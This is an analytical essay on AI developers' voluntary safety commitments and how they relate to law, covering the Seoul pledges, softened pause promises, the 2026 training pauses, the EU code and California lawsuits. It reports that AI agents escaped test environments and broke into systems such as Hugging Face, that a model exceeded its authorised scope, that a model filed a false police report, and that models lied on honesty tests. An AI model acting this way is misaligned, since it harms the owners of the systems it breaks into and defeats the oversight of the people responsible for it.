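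The promise to stop is unusually strong for a non-binding commitment, since keeping it could require a company to give up its main product. But signers could weaken it in several ways. They chose their own thresholds. The commitments covered only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that they did not apply to it. The text also allowed signers' approaches to "evolve in the future" if they published their reasons. That permission covers the numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise to stop, so a signer could argue that publishing its reasons would allow it to drop the promise without breaking the commitments.

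Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the announcement but said that other regulation would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitment. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also welcomed it and expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of the documents. This is how the twenty signers stood in December 2025:

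| Outcome | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | – |
| Published one by the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
| Published one late | xAI | NVIDIA |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

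Nine of the original sixteen signers met the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that those three frameworks inspired the commitments. Of the other thirteen original signers, six published a framework on time and xAI published one late. IBM summarised its existing rules on AI without addressing severe risks, and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices.

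Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the sixteen companies more strictly. It found that ten had failed to fulfil some part of the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments, and its chief executive said that day that advanced technology brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Nineteen months later, the company had not published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the other two Chinese signers had not published one either.

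xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. It missed that deadline too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version appeared in August. In December xAI replaced it with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it says complies with a new Californian law.

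The timing is the best evidence that the commitments changed something. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit. The companies that signed may already have been willing to write a framework, but that would hardly explain why these five finished at almost the same time. Without the summit as a deadline, some would probably have published later, and some perhaps not at all. Google DeepMind released its framework only days before the Seoul summit and may have had the summit in mind, so the three earlier frameworks are not a clear baseline for what companies would do without the commitments.

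Comparing signers with non-signers adds little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. Twelve of the twenty signers had published one. But both non-signers are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

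The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine developers, shows a similar pattern. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the commitments but had not written a safety framework by the end of 2025, received a D- and an F for their frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, also received a D- and an F.

Seven outside reviewers gave these grades, based mostly on public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a reason to grade Mistral's products differently, but it doesn't explain why the company had not published the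 document it promised.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research group on AI risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined how much risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

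Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores partly reflect the companies' choices, not just the difficulty of holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power.

The scores should be read with caution. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers also judged only what each framework contains, so the scores don't measure how careful a company is in practice or whether it follows its own rules. Their ranking puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, for instance, while assessments that also cover research and model reports put Google DeepMind well ahead.

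Stelling and colleagues did find some strengths, such as reasonably clear procedures at ten of the twelve companies for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks were much weaker on who could check those decisions. Seven companies did not mention internal audits of how they handled AI risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could verify. This undercuts Garfinkel's hope that the documents would help the public judge individual companies.

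The three companies whose frameworks predate the Seoul summit averaged 29%, compared with 16% for the nine that published later. This resembles the gap between early and late signers of the White House commitments, and selection again seems the most likely explanation. Developers that were worried about severe risks before anyone asked them to sign wrote more detailed documents. The commitments led other companies to publish frameworks, but most of these were weaker.

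METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each framework contains, which allows a direct check of the central promise of Seoul. Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contain conditions for halting its development. Only six contain both kinds of condition: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework contains neither.

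All twenty signers promised not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous, but by the end of 2025 only six had published rules that covered the whole promise. That count may be too high, because METR checked whether a framework had such rules and not how strict they were.

### Disputes over compliance

A company can publish a good framework and not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow theirs. It reports that Anthropic and G42 promised to commission third-party compliance reviews. Anthropic's promise covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

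The best-known complaint concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. It had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March release experimental. According to TIME, Google gave the model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing only after the release.

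The parliamentarians had a good case on openness, but a breach is hard to prove. Signers promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. The text sets no date for publishing the results and does not require government testing before release, which companies need only consider "as appropriate". Google could have done everything it promised and reported on it late. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defence, because the public could already use the model and could be harmed by it as easily as by a full release.

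xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any such report. Fortune (2025) set this against xAI's promise in Seoul to disclose what its models can do. xAI's draft framework, then five months old, had also included thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking skill exceeded them. When xAI published the final version in August, those thresholds were gone.

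The final version did contain one clear limit. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make this model more honest or just to train it until it passed the test, and a score so close to the limit is consistent with either.

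Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which collects alleged breaches of this kind, so her article is closer to an argument for one side than to an impartial audit. It also shows how much depends on who interprets the rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Nobody else had the authority to decide what the rule meant.

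### The pledge of computing power

The most precise safety promise by an AI developer came from OpenAI in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people and pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute, or computing power, is one of an AI company's scarcest resources. OpenAI used the same announcement to recruit researchers, so it benefited in part from the pledge immediately.

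Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never come close to providing 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

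These accounts come largely from people who had left OpenAI or were unhappy there, but they agree with one another, and the company could have refuted them by publishing figures. Outsiders could not check the pledge, although the number in it made that look easy. They could not see how much compute OpenAI had or who was using it, and the company had not promised to tell them.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that came to 100 units, the team was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team's share would be 1%. OpenAI seems not to have kept even this modest promise once other teams wanted the same machines.

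### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 allowed it to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, still bars OpenAI from deploying a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. But it adds that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

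OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The argument for the clause is that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it protects few people. This is sensible in an individual case, but the clause also means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

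Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found a similar change. The company can now consider how little risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Other wording became looser. The second version gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research, while the third refers only to "historical rates". A promise that the argument for a model's safety "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI likewise replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. Neither company published a record of its changes with reasons. The Seoul text lets signers change their approaches only if they explain the changes, so these unexplained edits are arguably clearer breaches than some of the larger changes.

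Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at length. It had described its original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed the pledge to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

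Gallagher recounts somewhat different reasons from two people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to be bound alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everyone involved had a reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

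His argument deserves more attention than Kaplan's because it applies to any promise whose signer also does the measuring. A strict rule can lead a company to measure less honestly, and the company may report more candidly once it has softened the rule. But letting somebody else measure would also address this problem. Anthropic moved in that direction only seven months later, when it promised to bring in outside evaluators.

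According to Gallagher, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns.

The earlier model of signing left out firms that sign in good faith and later find the promise too burdensome. The model can include them by adding r, the burden of openly changing the promise, which is mostly embarrassment. A firm will change its promise if r is smaller than both c, the burden of keeping it, and g + pL, the burden of breaking it. Suppose a firm signs when c is 2, r is 4 and g + pL is 11. It keeps its promise because c is the smallest of the three. If competition then raises c to 15, r becomes the smallest, so the firm changes the promise instead of keeping or breaking it.

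Outside verification raises p, the chance that someone sees a breach, and so makes breaking a promise riskier. It doesn't change r, because a public revision is already visible. Close verification could therefore lead to more revisions as well as fewer breaches.

The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on competitors. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting both development and release. The institute's index did not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

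A conditional promise can be useful when competitors would all prefer to move more slowly, because each can agree to hold back if the others do. But that requires each company to know what the others are doing, and the frameworks provide no way to find out. The frameworks' conditional clauses also let a company relax when a competitor is careless, without requiring it to do more when a competitor is careful.

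### The pauses of 2026

Having softened their promises to stop, two of the four companies then stopped some of their work. Between August and late September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back training, testing and, in one case, a finished model:

| Date | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
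| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The dates are when the companies announced the steps or, for the last step, when newspapers reported it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume the training it halted in September only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

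Most of these steps lasted weeks and covered part of a company's work, which is much less than the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all. Still, they delayed products in a market where companies compete to be first, and shelving a model due for release within weeks is expensive. If non-binding promises can restrain AI developers against their commercial interests, these pauses are where that restraint is most likely to be visible.

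The evidence that the promises changed conduct is strongest for OpenAI's first response to Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards "even during the development" of a model that reaches Critical, its highest risk category. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused the internal work that did not meet stricter controls, which is very close to what the framework prescribes. The framework had also given OpenAI tests and terms to use in making the decision. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. The rule therefore seems to have shaped how OpenAI developed and released Astra, without stopping either.

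But the break-ins by the two companies' models had come first. OpenAI linked its agents to one on 20 July, and Anthropic disclosed the first of its own cases at the end of that month. Any sensible company would tighten its controls after that, with or without a framework. The later steps also followed trouble with agents. News agencies gave different accounts of what led to the September pause, but in each account agents had accessed something they should not have.

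Anthropic's pause is the clearest evidence that the promises do not deserve most of the credit. It removed its pledge to pause unilaterally in February, but paused part of its training six months later. Although the general promise from Seoul still stood, Anthropic had published its reasons for not treating it as a unilateral duty, so something else must have been enough to cause the pause. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, that it exceeded its instructions, also fits OpenAI's framework poorly. In the version METR reviewed in December 2025, the main categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Exceeding instructions is alarming, but it does not by itself cross the threshold for any of these categories.

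Legal and public pressure is harder to separate from the incidents, because the incidents caused much of it. A US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, too late to explain the August pauses. However, Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into the companies before OpenAI disclosed its July incident. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, but a company whose agents have entered other people's systems faces larger legal risks than these fines.

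The incidents therefore explain the timing best. Earlier promises may have influenced the form of the response, especially at OpenAI in early August, and fear of regulators may have influenced how much the companies disclosed. This judgement is based on dates and public statements, and the companies' internal records could prove it wrong.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal safety group. The promise would deserve much more credit if such a report recommended pausing work on Astra before 20 July and cited the threshold as the reason, and less if the first recommendation came after the incident and discussed lawyers and customers. The way the pauses ended would also be evidence, because a company that acts on its framework should resume when the safeguards pass the tests it had set, while one that acts under pressure may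 resume when the attention fades.

Comparing companies could also help. Meta, whose own pledge the index rated as weakened or void, said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If companies that had no incident or inquiry also held back models at their stated thresholds, neither pressure nor a recent scare of their own could explain the decision.

The most useful evidence would come from a case where a model crosses a threshold in an internal test, no agent has escaped, and no journalist or regulator is asking. Until recently, outsiders would not have heard of such a case. METR's staff inside Anthropic can now see such results and publish what the company did about them, so for at least one developer, someone independent could report whether the rule alone was enough to make the company act.

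## The European code of practice, and how pledges relate to law

In Europe and California, an AI developer that ignores its own safety rules may now have to answer to a public authority as well as to its critics. On 10 July 2025, the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers versatile models such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. Signing is voluntary, but since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed duties on all developers of such models, whether or not they sign. Signing gives a developer a simpler way to show that it meets those duties, which makes the code a gated commitment.

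### What a signature is worth

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for developers of the most advanced ones. The chapters follow the duties in the Act, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A developer whose model could cause large-scale harm must also attack the model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

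According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signers benefit from "increased trust". Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that companies that decline to sign miss out on the legal certainty signers get. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

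The Commission can fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a 10% reduction would save it €60 million.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer that refuses to sign must meet the same legal obligations as one that signs, and find another way to prove that it does. In the earlier model of signing, c is therefore only the cost of what the code requires beyond the law. A company that believes the code only restates the law has almost no reason not to sign.

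### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission, by contrast, offers signers legal certainty. If Kaplan is right that the code goes beyond the Act, signing would have committed Meta to more than the law requires.

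xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes its statement that it "supports AI safety". xAI objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It still has to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but must show in its own way that it does.

xAI's choice is more informative than a plain yes or no. Most promises in the earlier cases came as a single package, so a signature did not reveal which parts the signer cared about. By splitting the code into chapters, the Commission let a company accept the part it found acceptable and openly reject the rest.

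Bertuzzi also reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline. But the Commission both offers the code and can fine companies that decline it, so signing is weaker evidence of goodwill than it would be if the Commission had no power to fine them.

A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, attracted many more signers. More than 180 organisations had signed it when the Commission published the first list in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The labelling rules apply to far more companies than the rules for general-purpose models do, so the difference in numbers is weak evidence of which code is more attractive.

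### Conduct since the code

It is hard to tell from companies' public documents which of them signed the code. SaferAI's researchers rated Meta's safety framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, although Google signed the code and Meta did not. Mistral also signed, but the Future of Life Institute gave its framework an F.

This doesn't prove that Mistral broke the code. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code may therefore have led signers to write and do things that outsiders cannot see. Disclosure to the AI Office is better than no outside verification, but it leaves researchers with little to measure.

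The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office used them within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The AI Office sent one set to developers, including some of the most advanced, asking about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

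The Commission has not named the companies. Arab48 reports that some are Chinese and points out that a request does not establish a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. No fine appears to have followed by early December.

Only 21 companies had signed the whole code, so at least ten of the 30 or more that had published no summary had not signed it. This would almost certainly be true whether or not signing changed conduct, because most developers never signed. A fair comparison would need the share of signers and the share of similar non-signers that published a summary on time, and the Commission has the information to make it.

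Even that comparison could show only whether signing adds anything to the effect of a law, not what a purely voluntary promise would do, because both groups have the same legal duties and face the same fines. If all the companies published their summaries, the law would be the main reason. If signers did so more often, part of the gap would be due to selection, since companies that find the rules easy to follow have more reason to sign.

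Signing may add less over time, because the code has become the standard for everyone. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. He represents developers in their dealings with the office, so he has seen this first-hand. If he is right, a company that refuses to sign still has to do most of the work. The code then influences non-signers too, so comparing them with signers understates its effect.

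### When a broken promise counts as deception

In the United States, by contrast, federal law does not require AI developers to adopt most of the safety measures they have promised, but a company that falsely claims to have adopted one may be deceiving its customers.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it probably affects what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

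Suppose a developer announces, "We test every new model in a sealed environment." A prosecutor who wants to turn this into a case has to establish several things in order:

1. The statement is specific enough to be false. "We take safety seriously" probably isn't.
2. It was false or misleading when people relied on it. If the company meant to keep its word and later changed its mind, an old promise about the future may not have been a lie, although repeating it afterwards could be.
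3. The statement reached customers, who could reasonably believe it.
4. It mattered to them. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might well care about sealed testing, while someone who wants help with a poem might not.

The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises this way. No general federal law requires American companies to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC can take action against a company that publishes one and ignores it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier settlement over its privacy claims.

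A summit pledge raises a further difficulty because the company makes it to a government, not its customers. A Californian case against Nike suggests that this may not protect the company. In 1998 Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which were in letters to newspapers and universities. The state's supreme court held in 2002 that such statements could be commercial speech, which is subject to the rules against misleading customers. The parties settled in 2003, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

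Vague wording makes a pledge easy to keep, as in the Munich accord, and hard to use in court. If a company names a test, a date or an amount, a prosecutor can check whether it did what it promised. Deception law therefore most affects companies that promise something definite, and may hardly affect those whose promises were empty from the start.

### The lawsuits of 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. According to Bonta, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal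 policies.

These are close to the claims in the invented example above. "Constant oversight" either happened or did not, and the complaint concerns what OpenAI said it was already doing, which avoids the problem of promises about the future. The alleged breach of internal policies is a less direct basis for a deception claim, because a policy cannot mislead customers unless the company told them about it.

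Bonta also accuses OpenAI of public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. This claim does not depend on any promise, so if he wins on it alone, the case will show that a company can be liable for dangerous testing, but not whether its pledges bind it.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the state was singling out the company over a problem every major developer had found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

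The fines for misleading statements could be small or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe 2 × 80 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be billions of dollars. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and for a court order to change how the company operates. That order might matter more than either fine.

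Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the OpenAI break-in and lists other incidents, including one in which an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not money. Private groups cannot collect the civil penalties available to the state.

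Other states have focused on what OpenAI told ordinary users. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and Sam Altman for deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with cases about harm to ChatGPT's users. These cases have more obvious victims than a broken summit pledge does, and developers may learn more from them about how courts interpret safety claims than about how courts interpret commitments to governments.

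Bonta's case also depended on an accident. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he first investigated the Hugging Face incident and then demanded documents about other incidents. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, he would probably have had no reason to ask how closely OpenAI was watching them. Deception law does little to help anyone discover a breach, though it raises the loss from one that is discovered.

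### California's SB 53

California passed a law in September 2025 that avoids most of these steps. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bans misleading statements about whether they have done so. The framework must address catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

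Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show only that a company broke its own rules, not that anyone relied on the framework or bought something because of it. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

Under SB 53, companies still write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, calls this a low floor. He says developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. A developer can also change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In terms of the earlier model, SB 53 raises the loss from breaking a promise but changes little about the burden of openly revising it.

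In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In the safety report released with the model, it had already set out a narrower reading, under which the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

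The timing weakens OpenAI's defence. Unclear wording can come to light after a rule is written, but OpenAI clarified this rule just as it was about to apply for the first time, and in a way that let the release go ahead. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI said its tests and its internal safety group had found no ability in the model to work alone for long periods, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of independent work. If that is right, the safeguards might have been due even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

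The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nothing public suggests that it has since decided the matter. Under SB 53 a court can settle what OpenAI's framework means, but only if the attorney general brings a case.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each category the model should get a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards OpenAI must use.

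OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish assessments under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

This allegation looks easier to decide than the first, which concerned the meaning of a sentence, because it concerns whether a listed step took place. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, the case depends on whether its framework or the law required it to publish them. If it never assigned them, the breach would be hard to deny and would concern the danger that materialised in July.

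### Whether enforceable promises shrink

If a promise can lead to a fine, a company has a reason to promise less. An invented example shows why promising less can be a good thing. A developer can promise strict testing, which costs 8 to carry out and brings 10 in public credit, or light testing, which costs 2 and brings 6. Breaking either promise costs the developer 3 if no law applies and 11 if one does.

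| What the developer does | Gain without a law | Gain with a law |
|---|---|---|
| Promises strict testing and does it | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Promises strict testing and does none | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 11 = −1 |
| Promises light testing and does it | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Promises light testing and does none | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 11 = −5 |

When there is no law, the developer promises strict testing but does none. Under a law, it promises only light testing but carries it out, so its conduct improves even though its promise is weaker.

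The result is worse with a developer that would test strictly anyway. Testing costs it nothing extra, so without a law it promises strict testing and gains 10. Now suppose a law exposes it to lawsuits over honest mistakes and disputed wording if it makes the strict promise, at an average cost of 5. It would gain 10 − 5 = 5 from the strict promise and 6 from the light one, so it makes the light one. It may still test strictly, but the public can no longer tell it apart from less careful developers, and no promise commits it to strict testing if its priorities change.

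The dates offer some evidence on whether this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But in April 2025, five months before California passed the law, OpenAI had already added the clause that lets it respond to less careful competitors. People at Anthropic said their reasons were competition and the pressure that the old rules put on staff, not the risk of fines. Companies might not admit to fearing lawsuits, but the softening began before the law and has a good explanation without it.

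OpenAI's two frameworks are more suggestive. OpenAI told Forlini that the voluntary Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. A company that keeps its legal promises in a separate document can word them cautiously and still make bolder statements elsewhere. But OpenAI's legal document was broader in one respect, since it covered loss of control. Its four risk categories are among those that the European Commission requires developers of the most advanced models to address. Regulation seems to have led OpenAI to add a promise, as well as giving it a reason to word its promises carefully.

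Meta's refusal to sign the European code is the clearest case of a company promising less. Kaplan objected to measures he thought went beyond the law, and signing would have given the Commission a standard for judging Meta. But Meta's legal duties stayed the same, so refusing reduced what it promised much more than what it had to do.

### Whether pledges keep laws away

Critics of voluntary commitments often worry that they make stricter laws less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, whose demands can lead to environmental laws. The researchers varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary efforts to protect the environment, then asked them about government regulation.

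Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The researchers controlled who read about which programme, so selection cannot explain the difference. The officials reacted in the same way as voters, although one might have expected people who work in government to be harder to satisfy.

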